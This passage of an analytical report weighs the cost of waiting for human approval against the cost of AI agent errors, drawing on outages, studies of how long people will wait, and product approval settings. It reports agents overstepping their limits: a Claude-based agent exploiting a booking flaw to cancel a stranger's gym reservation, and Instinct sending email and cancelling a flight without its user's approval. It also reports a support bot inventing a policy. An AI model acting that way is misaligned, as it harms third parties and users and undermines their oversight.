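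The outages of November 2026 show the opposite danger. On 17 November, the US National Security Agency (NSA) lost an internal network used for classified information. The agency said this happened during scheduled maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was more specific, saying that some systems did "not come back up" after being patched for serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. AI had recently helped to find those flaws.

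Clayton's account is direct evidence that urgent patching can cause an outage, but it omits how long the NSA had tested the patches and what attackers could have done in the meantime, so it isn't enough to judge whether the agency should have waited. In *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports a similar warning from former security officials that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase downtime.

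Not all of that month's outages fit this explanation. Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November, partly because of a defect in a network fix that the company had begun installing over the summer. The slow release had not exposed the defect in time. Grantham-Philips and colleagues also report that the government and the affected companies had found no evidence that a cyberattack caused the outages.

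An organisation can sometimes gain time to repair a software flaw by first blocking attacks that exploit it. Cloudflare tried this in December 2025, when attackers could exploit a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. It wanted to inspect more of each incoming request to stop malicious ones before they reached customers' sites. Its engineers released this protection gradually despite the urgency, but they caused an outage by turning off a testing tool on every server at once. That was a side task, and they could easily have done it in stages too.

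## Experiments and surveys on how long people will wait

A broken server loses money whether or not anyone is watching it, but a customer waiting for a reply can leave at any moment. If someone asks a shop at 14:00 whether a coat comes in blue, hears nothing, and buys one elsewhere at 14:15, a correct answer at 14:20 is useless. Someone who waits four minutes instead of two for an agent to summarise a long report may be bored or irritated, but the summary is just as useful.

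Only the shop has a wait cost in the sense of the break-even rule. Annoyance is a different kind of loss, though it also matters, particularly if the person stops using the service. Researchers measure it with satisfaction ratings, and they use purchases and further messages to see whether people stayed.

Satisfaction ratings can miss customers who leave without answering the survey. In the support chats studied in *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018), 84% of sessions had no survey result because customers could close the chat without answering, and some of them had presumably given up waiting. Park, Kim and colleagues (2015), in *Mining the Minds of Customers from Online Chat Logs*, examined more than 170,000 support chats and found that the mood of the conversation predicted satisfaction better than response time did. However, *The Co-Production of Service* (2020) estimates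 that when a support worker takes one standard deviation longer than average to write, the customer's chance of replying falls by 4.6% of its usual level, for example from 50% to about 48%.

### Sales enquiries

Oldroyd, McElheran and Elkington (2011) reported a much larger effect in *The Short Life of Online Sales Leads*, where they argued that most companies respond far too slowly to enquiries from their websites. According to the online sales blog of the company Vivocha, the researchers sent test enquiries to 2,241 American companies. Within an hour, 37% responded, while 16% took between one and 24 hours, 24% took longer, and 23% never responded.

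A second study covered 1.25 million enquiries to 42 companies. "Qualifying" a lead roughly means establishing that the person might really buy. Firms that tried to contact the customer within an hour were nearly seven times as likely to qualify the lead as firms that tried an hour later, and more than 60 times as likely as firms that waited at least 24 hours.

One of the article's authors, David Elkington, had a commercial interest in the subject. itbehere's *The Five-Minute Window* identifies him as the chief executive of InsideSales.com, which sold software for following up such enquiries. The company stood to gain if its customers believed that speed was essential, though that doesn't make the figures wrong.

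The figures also compare quick and slow contacts that were not assigned at random, and sales staff may call the most promising people first. Suppose speed has no effect on sales, and a firm receives 100 strong enquiries, of which 40% lead to a sale, and 100 weak ones, of which 4% do. If the staff call 90 of the strong enquiries and 10 of the weak ones within an hour, they sell to 36.4% of the people they call quickly and 7.6% of the rest. Quick calls then look almost five times as effective as slower ones.

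Well-run firms may also reply faster and sell better, and enquiries that arrive at night may get slower replies and come from less serious customers. A factor of 60 is hard to explain by selection alone, but the true effect of speed could be much smaller than the article's figures.

Some of the effect is probably real, because a person who has just filled in a form is likely to be near their phone. In earlier call records that Oldroyd analysed, the odds of reaching the person at all fell more than tenfold during the first hour. This matters less for an agent that replies in writing, since an email can wait until the customer returns. The comparison also starts at one hour, so it is little evidence of what a ten-minute hold would do.

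### Experiments on reply speed

*Speed Is a Signal* examined shorter delays, using about 11.66 million records from Fiverr, a website for hiring freelancers. It found that freelancers who took longer to answer a request were less likely to get the job. A supplement, *Fast Replies Increase Hiring Likelihood*, reports that replies that took one to five minutes were associated with about 15% lower odds of a hire than the fastest replies, and those that took six to ten minutes with about 29% lower odds.

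Good freelancers may simply be quicker to reply, so the researchers also ran experiments. The three main ones had 3,603 participants. Participants preferred to hire providers who replied faster, even when they had other information about the providers' quality. They took a quick reply as a sign that the provider would be easy to reach later.

A late reply can lose a seller the job even if its content is just as good, because buyers treat the delay as information about the seller. Speed may be a weaker signal when an AI agent replies, because a buyer who knows that software sent the reply can infer little from its speed about the person who will do the work.

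Delay can help a buyer. Kellogg Insight's *In Price Negotiations, Every Second Counts* describes research on haggling on eBay. Buyers were less likely to buy the longer sellers took to respond, but sellers were more likely to accept a buyer's price when the buyer took longer. Buyers took about six hours on average to make a counteroffer. An agent haggling to buy a used bicycle might therefore lose nothing by waiting for its user's approval, and might even get a better price, unless another buyer turns up.

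*Instant Answering in E-Commerce Buyer-Seller Messaging using Message-to-Question Reformulation* (2024) reports a live trial on a shopping site that compared customers whose questions went to the seller with customers who first got an instant automatic answer. Significantly more of the second group bought the product within a week, but the company kept the purchase rates confidential. The trial changed who wrote the answer as well as how fast it came, so it is better evidence for automatic answers as a whole than for speed alone.

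### Short delays in chatbots

Some chatbots delay their replies on purpose to seem more human. In *Opposing Effects of Response Time*, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2022) had 202 people in a laboratory talk to a chatbot that replied either instantly or after a delay. The delay affected how human the chatbot seemed, which in turn affected how willing people were to use it again. This indirect effect was positive for people who had never used a chatbot and negative for those who had.

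The researchers attribute the difference to people's expectations. Newcomers have only chatted with humans, who need time to type, while experienced users compare the chatbot with others that answer at once. Far more people have used chatbots since then, so the group that liked the delay has probably shrunk.

A field experiment that varied delay is harder to interpret. In *Estimating the Impact of 'Humanizing' Customer Service Chatbots*, Schanke, Burtch and Ray (2020) worked with an American shop that buys used clothes. Its chatbot asked 323 customers what they wanted to sell, made an offer and produced a shipping label if they accepted. The researchers randomly gave the chatbot none, some or all of three features: a human name with informal language, a joke, and a delay that imitated typing at 70 words a minute, or half a minute for a 35-word message.

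About 2.6% of customers completed the process without any of these features, and 13.4% did with all three. But the main analysis considered only how many features were present, not which ones, so the delay may have helped, made no difference, or done harm that the other two outweighed. Only about 27 people completed the process. A second experiment with 546 people tested the human name and language without the delay and found a gain of about five percentage points, which suggests that the delay was not necessary.

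Fast replies can backfire after a chatbot has failed. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes a year-long experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas with 138 support workers and more than 250,000 conversations. Workers who got AI-suggested replies answered 22% faster, and their messages showed more empathy. But customers who had just come from an unhelpful bot sometimes took a very quick reply to mean they were still talking to a bot. In those conversations, a slower reply improved their mood.

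In other conversations, faster answers helped little because slow answers were not the problem. Customers who complained repeatedly about late deliveries hardly became happier, since their parcels were still late.

The pauses in these chatbot experiments give software enough time to review a reply, but they are too short for a person to do so. If a customer accepts a five-second pause, a program can use it to check whether a price in the reply matches the price list.

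### The cost of a wrong instant reply

In April 2025, users of Cursor, a programming tool, found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One emailed the company and got a reply signed "Sam", which said that a subscription covered only one device for security reasons. Sam was an AI support bot, and Cursor had no such policy. The reply spread on Reddit and Hacker News, and some users said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, apologised publicly. He said users could work on several machines and that the company was investigating whether a change to its login security had caused the problem.

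Holding the reply for review would probably have done little harm, because the user had sent an email and few people expect an answer to an email within minutes. An employee who knew the subscription terms would have spotted the mistake at once, though someone approving hundreds of drafts a day might have let it through because the explanation sounded plausible. The public cancellations don't show how many customers Cursor lost in the end, or how many other users its bot had helped.

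Customers may also remember such errors longer than a wait. Layne Haaksma, an analyst at the research firm Metrigy, told Fortune that AI's mistakes "really stick with consumers" (Hong, 2026, *Fast-food execs keep pushing for more AI systems*). This is an analyst's judgement about AI in general, and the article has no figures on waiting for comparison.

The Fiverr estimates allow a rough comparison between a late reply and a wrong one. Suppose an agent answers requests for a freelance designer, who wins 10% of jobs when the reply is immediate and earns $200 on each. If a hold of six to ten minutes lowers the odds by 29%, the designer wins about 7.3% of jobs, and each request is worth $5.40 less. Suppose also that 3% of the agent's replies contain a serious error, such as a price far below cost, and that the designer would catch half of these errors. The hold then pays only if an error costs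 more than about $350:

0.03 × 0.5 × $350 ≈ 0.97 × $5.40

An agent should therefore wait if it could offer a $2,000 website for $200, but not if it could only get the designer's opening hours wrong. The estimate of the value of speed is on the high side, because it assumes that reply times account for the whole difference between fast and slow freelancers on Fiverr.

### Replying at once and committing later

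A reply often contains several statements, and usually only one or two of them could cost the company much. For example, if a customer writes at 14:02 that a blender arrived broken and asks for a refund, the agent can hold back only the promise to pay. It can immediately reply that it has found the order, ask for a photograph, and say that a colleague will decide about the refund by 14:30.

Human support staff already work this way. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* attributes many of the long gaps in its chats to staff asking customers to wait, with messages such as "Would you mind holding on for a few minutes while I check". The Fiverr experiments give some reason to think a prompt acknowledgement helps, since quick replies made people more likely to hire a freelancer regardless of what the message said. But those participants were choosing a freelancer, and a customer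 with a broken blender may care much more about the refund than about a quick acknowledgement.

For this to work, the agent has to recognise which statements commit the company. Statements about refunds, prices, delivery dates and contract terms are obvious cases. The Cursor reply would have been easy to overlook because it promised nothing and looked like a simple explanation. A company could require the agent to check that any policy it mentions appears in the published terms, and to hold the reply if it doesn't. Under that rule, Cursor's bot could have truthfully told the user straight away that somebody was looking into the logouts.

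The company can shorten the remaining wait by authorizing the agent in advance to grant small refunds, such as those of up to $50. Staff then need to review only the larger ones, and most customers may never notice the limit.

An acknowledgement can also irritate people if nothing follows. In online experiments reported in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025) found that participants chose a chatbot less often than they would have if they had only wanted to minimise their expected time. A major reason was reluctance to go through a gatekeeper, a first stage that passes the customer on if it can't solve the problem. An agent that hands a refund to a colleague creates a similar second stage. It should at least pass on the order number and the photograph, so that the customer doesn't have to explain the problem again.

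### The limits of 0.1, 1 and 10 seconds

Software designers often work with three limits. A response within 0.1 seconds feels immediate, one within a second lets people keep their train of thought, and after about 10 seconds their attention wanders. The limits go back to a 1968 paper by Robert Miller on human-computer interaction. Miller based his reasoning partly on conversation, where a pause of about four seconds can break continuity. Stuart Card and colleagues developed the idea, and the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen later made the three limits widely known.

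*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) treats the limits as approximate ranges, not exact boundaries. The limits also describe how long people pay attention, not how long an answer stays useful. Someone who looks away after ten seconds can look back after thirty and find a train timetable just as useful, if the train hasn't left.

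Experiments have found that even short delays change what people do. Tan and colleagues cite research on web search in which people noticed delays of more than about a second and preferred to click on the page that loaded faster, even when the content was the same. In another experiment, adding half a second after every action in a data-analysis tool led people to explore less of the data and make fewer or poorer observations. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites controlled experiments in which people using slower pages performed worse, thought less of the site and were less inclined to return.

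These delays occurred repeatedly. Someone who clicks 200 times in a data-analysis tool waits an extra 100 seconds in total, but the bigger problem may be that each pause discourages the next click. A single hold before a payment interrupts the user only once, so the web experiments are a better guide to an agent that asks for approval at every step than to one that asks at the end.

People accept a wait more readily when they can see work going on. Ryan Buell and Michael Norton showed this in 2011 with mock travel and dating sites. According to Chen and colleagues, participants who watched the travel site list the airlines it was searching valued the service more than those who got identical results at once. The display had this effect regardless of how many airlines the site really searched.

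But longer waits didn't add to this effect. When the researchers varied the wait from 10 to 60 seconds, people always valued the service more with the display than without it, and tended to value it less as the wait grew. A message such as "A colleague is checking your refund" may therefore make a hold more tolerable, but it doesn't reduce what the customer loses by waiting. The message should also be true, because an animation of a check nobody is making persuades customers to wait without giving them the protection of a real check.

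### Waiting for language models

Tan and colleagues tested whether the older findings apply to language models. They had 240 people use GPT-4o for writing tasks or for advice, such as improving an email to a friend. The first word of each answer appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, and the rest followed at a fixed speed.

| | 2 seconds | 9 seconds | 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed a delay (writing tasks) | 29% | 61% | 80% |
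| Noticed a delay (advice tasks) | 24% | 73% | 83% |
| Thoughtfulness of the answers, out of 7 | 5.76 | 6.09 | 6.11 |

People who waited longer rated the answers as more thoughtful, although the same model wrote all of them. They also found answers more useful after 9 seconds than after 2. The delay did not change how many questions they asked. Of the 140 people who noticed the delay, about 31% thought the AI was thinking or processing, and only 7% described the wait as frustrating or disruptive.

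The participants were paid to finish their tasks, which gave them a reason to stay that a customer in a chat window does not have. Five of them said they had used the wait productively, for example to plan their next question.

Chen and colleagues studied people who could leave at any time. Their first data source was compar:IA, a French government website where visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. To save money, the site sometimes replayed an old answer to the same question. A replay typically appeared in 0.3 seconds, while new answers to the same questions took 4.3 seconds and appeared bit by bit.

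For 265 texts that received votes in both forms, the same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters were also more likely to call the instant version superficial or incorrect. Part of the gap seems to come from the contrast with a second answer that was still appearing, because the instant version's disadvantage was smaller when both answers were replays.

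The delay or the gradual display made the answers look better without improving them, so neither experiment supports holds. A company that relied on such ratings could wrongly conclude that a pause had made its service more accurate.

Chen and colleagues found a different effect from longer waits in 324,029 compar:IA conversations, where both answers appeared gradually but heavy traffic sometimes slowed them down. Slower answers won no more votes than faster ones, and visitors were less likely to ask another question. About 23% normally did so, and each doubling of the wait lowered this by about 1.3 percentage points.

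Most of the loss came from the longest waits:

| Group of conversations | Median wait | Follow-up questions, compared with the fastest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest eight tenths | 10 to 40 seconds | Less than half a point's difference |
| Ninth tenth | 55 seconds | 0.9 points lower |
| Slowest tenth | 111 seconds | 3.6 points lower |

The researchers found an effect in the same direction in about 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from WildChat, a collection of conversations that people agreed to share. People were less likely to continue the conversation after heavy traffic delayed a reply.

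It is hard to tell how much a missing follow-up question matters, because the visitor may have lost interest in something trivial or may have needed the second answer and gone without it. Still, people left more often when they waited nearly two minutes, and getting a person's approval will usually take at least that long.

### Waiting for agents

Agents often take minutes, which is long enough for people to start something else. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company, nearly all of whom used agents several times a day. One said an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Ten of the 12 often watched the agent work to catch mistakes, and one had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. But most found the agent's running notes hard to follow, and watching often felt like a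 waste of time. Eleven also switched to other work, and seven looked at their phones or social media.

The researchers then asked 16 people to use agents to make short videos or simple web tools. The median wait was about 75 seconds. With the ordinary software, people left the agent's browser tab during 26 of 56 waits to answer their manager's questions, read email or look at lunch menus.

If an agent works for 75 seconds and then asks for approval, its user may already have left. The hold then lasts until the user remembers to come back, which could take much longer than the work itself. One interviewee said they missed the moment an agent finished "all the time", even when they were trying to watch for it. A faster agent could therefore shorten the hold as well as the computation, because its user would still be looking at the screen when the request appeared.

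Pu and colleagues tried to keep people involved during waits with Sidecar, a second chat panel that lists decisions the agent has made and suggests ideas to consider. With Sidecar, people left the tab in only 7 of 63 waits. They also noticed things they had forgotten to specify, which they would otherwise have discovered only in the finished product. The extra checking added no delay because people did it while the agent was working, but it did add mental effort, particularly when the suggestions got too far ahead of the agent's work. The study was small, and people may pay more attention in a one-hour research session than they normally would.

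### What companies accept from their agents

Many companies say slow agents are good enough. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people who build agents, including 86 whose systems were in use or on trial (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2026). Of the 53 who answered a question about response times, 66% allowed their agents minutes or longer to respond.

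Fewer people answered a question about whether latency was an obstacle. Latency was a critical problem for 14.8% of the agents and a marginal one for 59.3%, where "marginal" meant that the agent was slower than its builders wanted but fast enough to use. These percentages match 4 and 16 answers out of 27, so one more "critical" answer among the 27 would have raised that share to almost 19%.

The interviews explain much of this tolerance. One agent prepares requests for insurance approval on behalf of medical staff, and another helps engineers sort through incident reports. The teams said that even an agent that takes five minutes is more than ten times as fast as giving the task to a colleague, who may be busy with more important work. Some agents process requests in hourly or overnight batches, where a 20-minute hold might make no difference.

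Surveys of deployed agents also miss the projects that companies abandoned or never started because an agent would have been too slow. For example, companies might consider 100 possible agents, half of which must respond within seconds. They launch 40 of the 50 that can be slow but only 5 of the 50 that must be fast, because the rest don't work well enough. A survey of the 45 agents in use would find that speed is critical for 11% of them, although it was critical for half of the original ideas.

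The survey also covered how long agents take to run, not approvals. Yet people were closely involved in most of these systems, with 68% of the agents taking at most ten steps before a person stepped in. A team can work this way if it has chosen a task with plenty of time, so its habits are a poor guide for an agent that bids in auctions or books popular restaurants.

Voice agents, which two of the 20 teams were building, were the clear exception. Both teams were still working to match the pace of human conversation. Someone on the phone notices a silence within seconds and may think the line has gone dead. A voice agent can say it is checking something, as a person would, but it can't do so after every sentence.

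One team in the study avoided most of its agent's computing time by preparing a database of common requests and the right action for each. The agent could then look up a similar request instead of working out a response from scratch. Staff could also check the prepared actions before any customer called, when a delay would do no harm.

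## How competition affects confirmations and holds in agent products

If people leave services that keep them waiting, companies that make agents have a reason to ask for fewer confirmations. Agents also compete with each other when several of them try to get the same table or ticket. A company can face either kind of competition without the other.

### Racing for a table and competing for users

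Suppose two agents from different companies find the last free table at the same moment, and their users are equally quick to reply. If both agents ask for approval, each user has an even chance of getting the table. If only one asks, the other agent's user gets it. If neither asks, the chances are even again, but neither user has checked the booking. Traders who paid for faster cables similarly ended up with little advantage over each other. If a third agent can book within a second, the other two lose the table whether or not they ask.

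An agent can also get ahead by interfering with other people's bookings. The OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026) describes an agent running on Anthropic's Claude that exploited a security flaw in a gym's booking system and cancelled another person's reservation, which moved the agent's owner up the waiting list. The description is an AI-generated summary, so its details are uncertain. A hold would have given the owner a chance to stop the cancellation, but the owner benefited from it.

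Competition for users does not require a scarce item. Suppose two companies each have a million users and earn $10 a year from each one. Both ask for approval before every purchase. If only one of them stops asking, it attracts 20% of the other's users. But more mistakes then get through, and refunds and complaints cost it $1.80 a year per user. The table shows one company's yearly profit:

| | Rival keeps its hold | Rival drops its hold |
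|---|---|---|
| Company keeps its hold | $10 million | $8 million |
| Company drops its hold | $9.84 million | $8.2 million |

Neither company wants to drop its hold first, because it would earn $9.84 million instead of $10 million. But if one does so anyway, perhaps because it is a start-up that cares more about growth than profit, the other does better by following, and both then earn $8.2 million.

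The outcome depends on what mistakes cost the company. If m is the yearly profit per user, s the share of users who switch and e the yearly cost of the extra mistakes per user, then

- dropping the hold first pays if e < ms ÷ (1 + s),
- dropping it after the rival has done so pays if e < ms.

In the example, these limits are $1.67 and $2. If mistakes cost less than $1.67 per user, each company drops its hold whatever the other does. Between $1.67 and $2, it drops the hold only if its rival does. Above $2, it loses money by dropping the hold, even if its rival has dropped its own. If users don't care enough about interruptions to switch, both limits are zero and a company never gains by dropping its hold.

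A company can also keep the hold for only its riskiest actions. Suppose its rival has dropped all holds, and under this compromise the company loses 4% of its users and mistakes cost it $0.30 per remaining user. It then earns 0.96 million × $9.70, or about $9.3 million, more than it would from either choice in the right-hand column of the table.

### How the settings changed from 2025 to 2026

OpenAI's products have moved towards this kind of compromise. When ChatGPT agent launched in July 2025, it asked for permission before "actions of consequence", according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*. It also had a "watch mode", described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, that required the user to supervise it on some websites. OpenAI has since replaced that agent with ChatGPT Work, introduced on 9 July 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes* (2026) describe users approving important actions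 during a ChatGPT Work task.

A month earlier, OpenAI had changed the rules for apps that businesses connect to ChatGPT. Under the new default, ChatGPT can read from these apps without asking, but it needs approval for actions that could have significant effects elsewhere, reveal sensitive information or be hard to undo, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu release notes* (2026). Administrators can choose a stricter setting, such as asking before every use.

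OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists the current options, which range from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions". In between, a user can let ChatGPT read freely, or let it also take low-risk actions. OpenAI warns that "Allow all actions" carries elevated risk. The standard account-wide menu doesn't include it, but it may be available for a single app. Some personal accounts also get an "Always allow" button when ChatGPT asks for approval. The button isn't available to members of company-managed workspaces or for actions that need extra safety review.

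Sometimes ChatGPT refuses a sensitive action without asking for approval. For a user in a hurry, an immediate refusal can be better than a hold, because they can still go to the website and do it themselves.

OpenAI has also added checks where it let its agents do more. ChatGPT Work can use a web browser that runs on OpenAI's computers. In an earlier edition of *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, OpenAI told users to keep to public websites that needed no login or payment. Its later instructions allow logins through a secure form, and ChatGPT may ask the user to approve a website before visiting it. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, from August 2026, found that ChatGPT asked before every new website by default, though users could change this. Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, have similar choices. A second model checks each login request for signs of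 phishing, which adds protection without making the agent wait for a person.

On 13 November 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets an agent pay with a saved card. Before each payment, the user reviews the seller, items, total and card, then approves with a fingerprint or face scan. OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026) present the wallet as a convenience because the user no longer has to type card details. The wallet shortens the approval, but the user must still be present when the agent reaches the checkout.

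Companies that build their own agents in ChatGPT have more freedom over approvals. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, these agents need a person's approval by default before they change anything in another system, but the builder can change that default. The builder may not be the person harmed if the agent makes a mistake.

Anthropic offers a wider choice for Claude in Chrome, which operates the user's own browser. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists three modes:

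- In the manual mode, which Anthropic used to call "Ask before acting", Claude waits for approval before each action.
- In the automatic mode, Claude checks each action for safety, blocks those it judges unsafe and asks the user only when needed.
- In the third mode, Claude skips all approvals.

The automatic mode replaces most holds with a check by the model. The check is much faster than waiting for a person, but it may miss a mistake the user would catch, such as choosing the wrong branch of a restaurant.

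According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the user describes a task, reviews Gemini's plan and clicks a button to begin. Gemini sends a notification if it needs the user to complete a step. Reviewing the plan adds little delay if the user does it before tickets go on sale, but the user can still lose the ticket if Gemini needs their help during the sale. Meta's Muse, as described earlier, always asks before making a purchase and, by default, asks before other important actions.

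None of OpenAI's categories depends on how soon an opportunity will end, so ChatGPT Wallet requires the same approval for a concert ticket about to sell out as for a sweater that will be in stock all month.

Undoing an action may also be harder than taking it. *ChatGPT can book restaurant reservations for you* (Komando, 2026) explained in August 2026 that ChatGPT could make a booking through OpenTable, Resy or Yelp, but the user had to change or cancel it on the booking site. An agent that books first and cancels after two hours without a reply, as suggested earlier, would need to be able to cancel as well as book.

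### What an approval rate can show

A company that wants to remove unnecessary confirmations might start with those that users nearly always approve. But a high approval rate can mean that the agent is nearly always right or that users approve without looking. Suppose two agents each make 10,000 requests:

| | Agent with needless requests | Agent with careless users |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that users approve | 9,800 | 9,800 |
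| Correct requests that users reject | 190 | 190 |
| Wrong requests that users reject | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong requests that users approve | 0 | 490 |

The first agent makes only ten mistakes, and its users catch them all. They also reject 190 correct requests because they have changed their minds. The second agent makes 500 mistakes, and its users reject 2% of its requests roughly at random. Both agents have a 98% approval rate, and even examining the rejected requests would reveal no difference between them.

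The approval rate limits how much good the hold can do. If users reject 2% of requests, they catch mistakes in at most 2% of them. When a mistake costs $50, the hold prevents an average loss of at most $1 per request, whichever explanation is right. For the $20,000 payment used earlier, the limit is $400, so a high approval rate would not justify removing that hold.

The company can drop the first agent's requests with little harm. Dropping the second agent's requests would save time, but 490 mistakes were already getting through, so that agent needs a better check.

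To tell the cases apart, the company needs to examine a random sample of approved actions. It could also occasionally show users a request that is deliberately wrong, such as a booking for the wrong day, and block the action if they approve it. The time users spend on each request is also useful evidence. Half a second is too short to read a long email, but it may be enough to read "Restart the test?"

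Automatic approval among experienced users is equally ambiguous. They may have learned which tasks the agent does well, or they may be tired of answering approval requests. The mix of users can also change. Suppose 20 of 100 new users turn on automatic approval and the other 80 approve each action by hand. If half of those 80 later stop using the agent because it interrupts them too much, the share using automatic approval rises from 20% to 33% (20 of 60), although nobody has changed their settings. A company would have to follow the same people over time to find out how experience affects them.

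### The Instinct case

Instinct, an assistant that takes requests by text message, has attracted attention for asking little of its users. It can finish a booking by taking a one-time login code from the user's Gmail account, according to Captain Compliance, a privacy firm's blog. Many other agents would have to wait for the user to type in the code. This access also lets Instinct read everything else in the inbox.

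In August 2026, Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, reported that the AI assistant Instinct had sent an email from her account without checking with her. The email was harmless, but she said it broke her trust, and she disconnected Instinct from her email. Instinct's maker, Spear Street Technology, later said it took early users' security concerns seriously and had made changes to prevent some actions, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* (2026). SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns amid praise*, summarising a TechCrunch report, adds that users had found the assistant easy to trick with phishing messages.

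The cancelled flight and the $200 restaurant fee described earlier became widely known in September. According to Direct Message News, Instinct reportedly cancelled the flight before showing what this would cost. The outlet's headline calls the $200 a no-show fee, which would suggest that nobody noticed the booking before the meal, but its text calls it a cancellation fee, which would suggest that somebody did. Spear Street's reply about security was too general to settle either case.

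Investors were still interested in Instinct. Direct Message News reported on 15 September that the company had been seeking another $1 billion the previous Thursday, at a valuation reportedly close to Lufthansa's, though this does not show that it raised the money. The investment firms Kleiner Perkins and Conviction had already invested by the time of TechCrunch's report in August, before the flight and the fee became news.

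Direct Message News interprets the valuation as a bet that sellers, card companies and users will pay for the agent's mistakes. Investors could also have expected Instinct to fix the errors, which the outlet thinks its engineers can probably do. Complaints about unauthorised actions did not immediately end the company's plans to raise money, but the case is weak evidence that investors reward companies for leaving out confirmations.

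Instinct has accepted a strict limit in at least one area. In November, it gained a connection to its American users' financial accounts through Plaid, a company that links apps to banks. The connection is read-only, according to PYMNTS's *Plaid Powers Instinct AI Assistant’s Ability to Have Personalized Financial Conversations* (2026), so Instinct can discuss a user's finances but not move their money.

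### Evidence of competitive pressure

None of the settings described above comes with direct evidence that a company dropped a hold because of a rival, such as a statement from the company, internal documents released in a lawsuit, or figures showing users leaving for an agent that asks for confirmation less often. OpenAI promotes Wallet as a way to avoid entering card details again, and Anthropic describes its permission modes as a balance between productivity and security.

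The indirect evidence is stronger. The travel industry publication Skift (2026) featured Instinct under the headline "A Viral AI Bot Just Showed Travel What Frictionless Actually Means" and told travel companies that talking about easy booking is different from delivering it. Managers who read this may well feel pressure to remove steps. But many of the steps that annoy travellers are forms and repeated logins, which a company can remove and still keep the final confirmation.

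Companies might also loosen their settings simply because their agents have improved. If an agent's error rate falls from 10% to 2% and nothing else changes, a hold prevents only a fifth as much loss. Every company whose agent improved would then have a reason to ask for confirmation less often, even if it had no rivals. Two companies that loosened their settings in the same month might both be responding to better models.

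A company could measure pressure from users by randomly giving some of them fewer confirmations and counting how many in each group leave. Researchers outside the company could check whether it loosened its settings soon after a rival did, even though its own agent had not become more reliable.

Stanton gave an agent less access after it acted without asking, which is a small piece of direct evidence in the other direction. In a survey reported in PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026), 52% of consumers wanted to choose how they pay when an agent reaches the checkout on a $300 purchase, so many people apparently want some say at that point. But choosing a card is different from checking the purchase, and people who want a choice in a survey may still tap "approve" without reading.

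The claim that competition is reducing confirmations is plausible, but it is mostly an inference. OpenAI's record only partly fits the claim, because the company let users approve low-risk actions in advance but required a fingerprint or face scan for purchases.

### Refunds, liability and merchants' rules

The pressure to drop a hold also depends on who pays for mistakes. For the $20,000 payment, the hold prevented an average loss of $200 and cost $4.90. If the user bears 98% of the loss from mistakes, the company saves only $4 by keeping the hold. If the delay drives away $4.90 in business, the company has a reason to drop a hold that is clearly worth having. Refunds and legal liability make that less likely because they shift more of the loss onto the company.

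Users can currently have trouble getting their money back when an agent buys something without permission. Luitel (2026) gives the example of a person who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The shop has a record of an order from the user's account, the agent's maker has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task.

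A confirmation that shows the shirt and the price would provide that connection. It would help the user if the user had refused the purchase, and the company if the user had approved it. A company may therefore keep a confirmation step for the record it creates, even if the step rarely catches a mistake. A signed limit agreed in advance could serve the same purpose without delaying checkout.

Banks and card companies have their own reasons to want such records. Fortune (2026) reports that banks worry about customers who deny having authorised an agent's purchase. Visa's arrangement with OpenAI includes spending limits and approvals. Even if users find these protections annoying, a company that relies on a card network for payments can't freely drop them.

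Advertising can increase a company's legal risk. Companies often state in their terms of service that an agent may be wrong and that users should check its bookings. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *AI Concierge Services* (2026) warns that these disclaimers are less convincing when the company sells the service as a hands-free booking assistant. A company that advertises that users don't have to check anything may find it harder to blame them for not checking.

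Merchants can also undo the benefit of acting quickly. *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* (Cross, 2026) reports that on 11 November 2026 United banned unauthorised AI agents from booking or changing tickets and reserved the right to cancel any reservation they make. An agent that skips its user's approval might get the last cheap seat, but United could later cancel the booking. As with eBay's ban, waiting for the user's approval would presumably not help.

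United's reasons for the ban were partly commercial. Cross reports that its chief executive, Scott Kirby, wants to avoid a new intermediary between the airline and its customers. The airline also cites aviation rules that require passengers to make certain declarations themselves at check-in. *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (Stoltz, 2026) treats the ban as a reason for travellers to reconsider how they use AI to find and buy flights.

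In November, PYMNTS reported that JPMorgan Chase was blocking agents from shopping with credit card details that customers had given them. For those customers, an agent without any holds would reach the checkout quickly but fail to pay.
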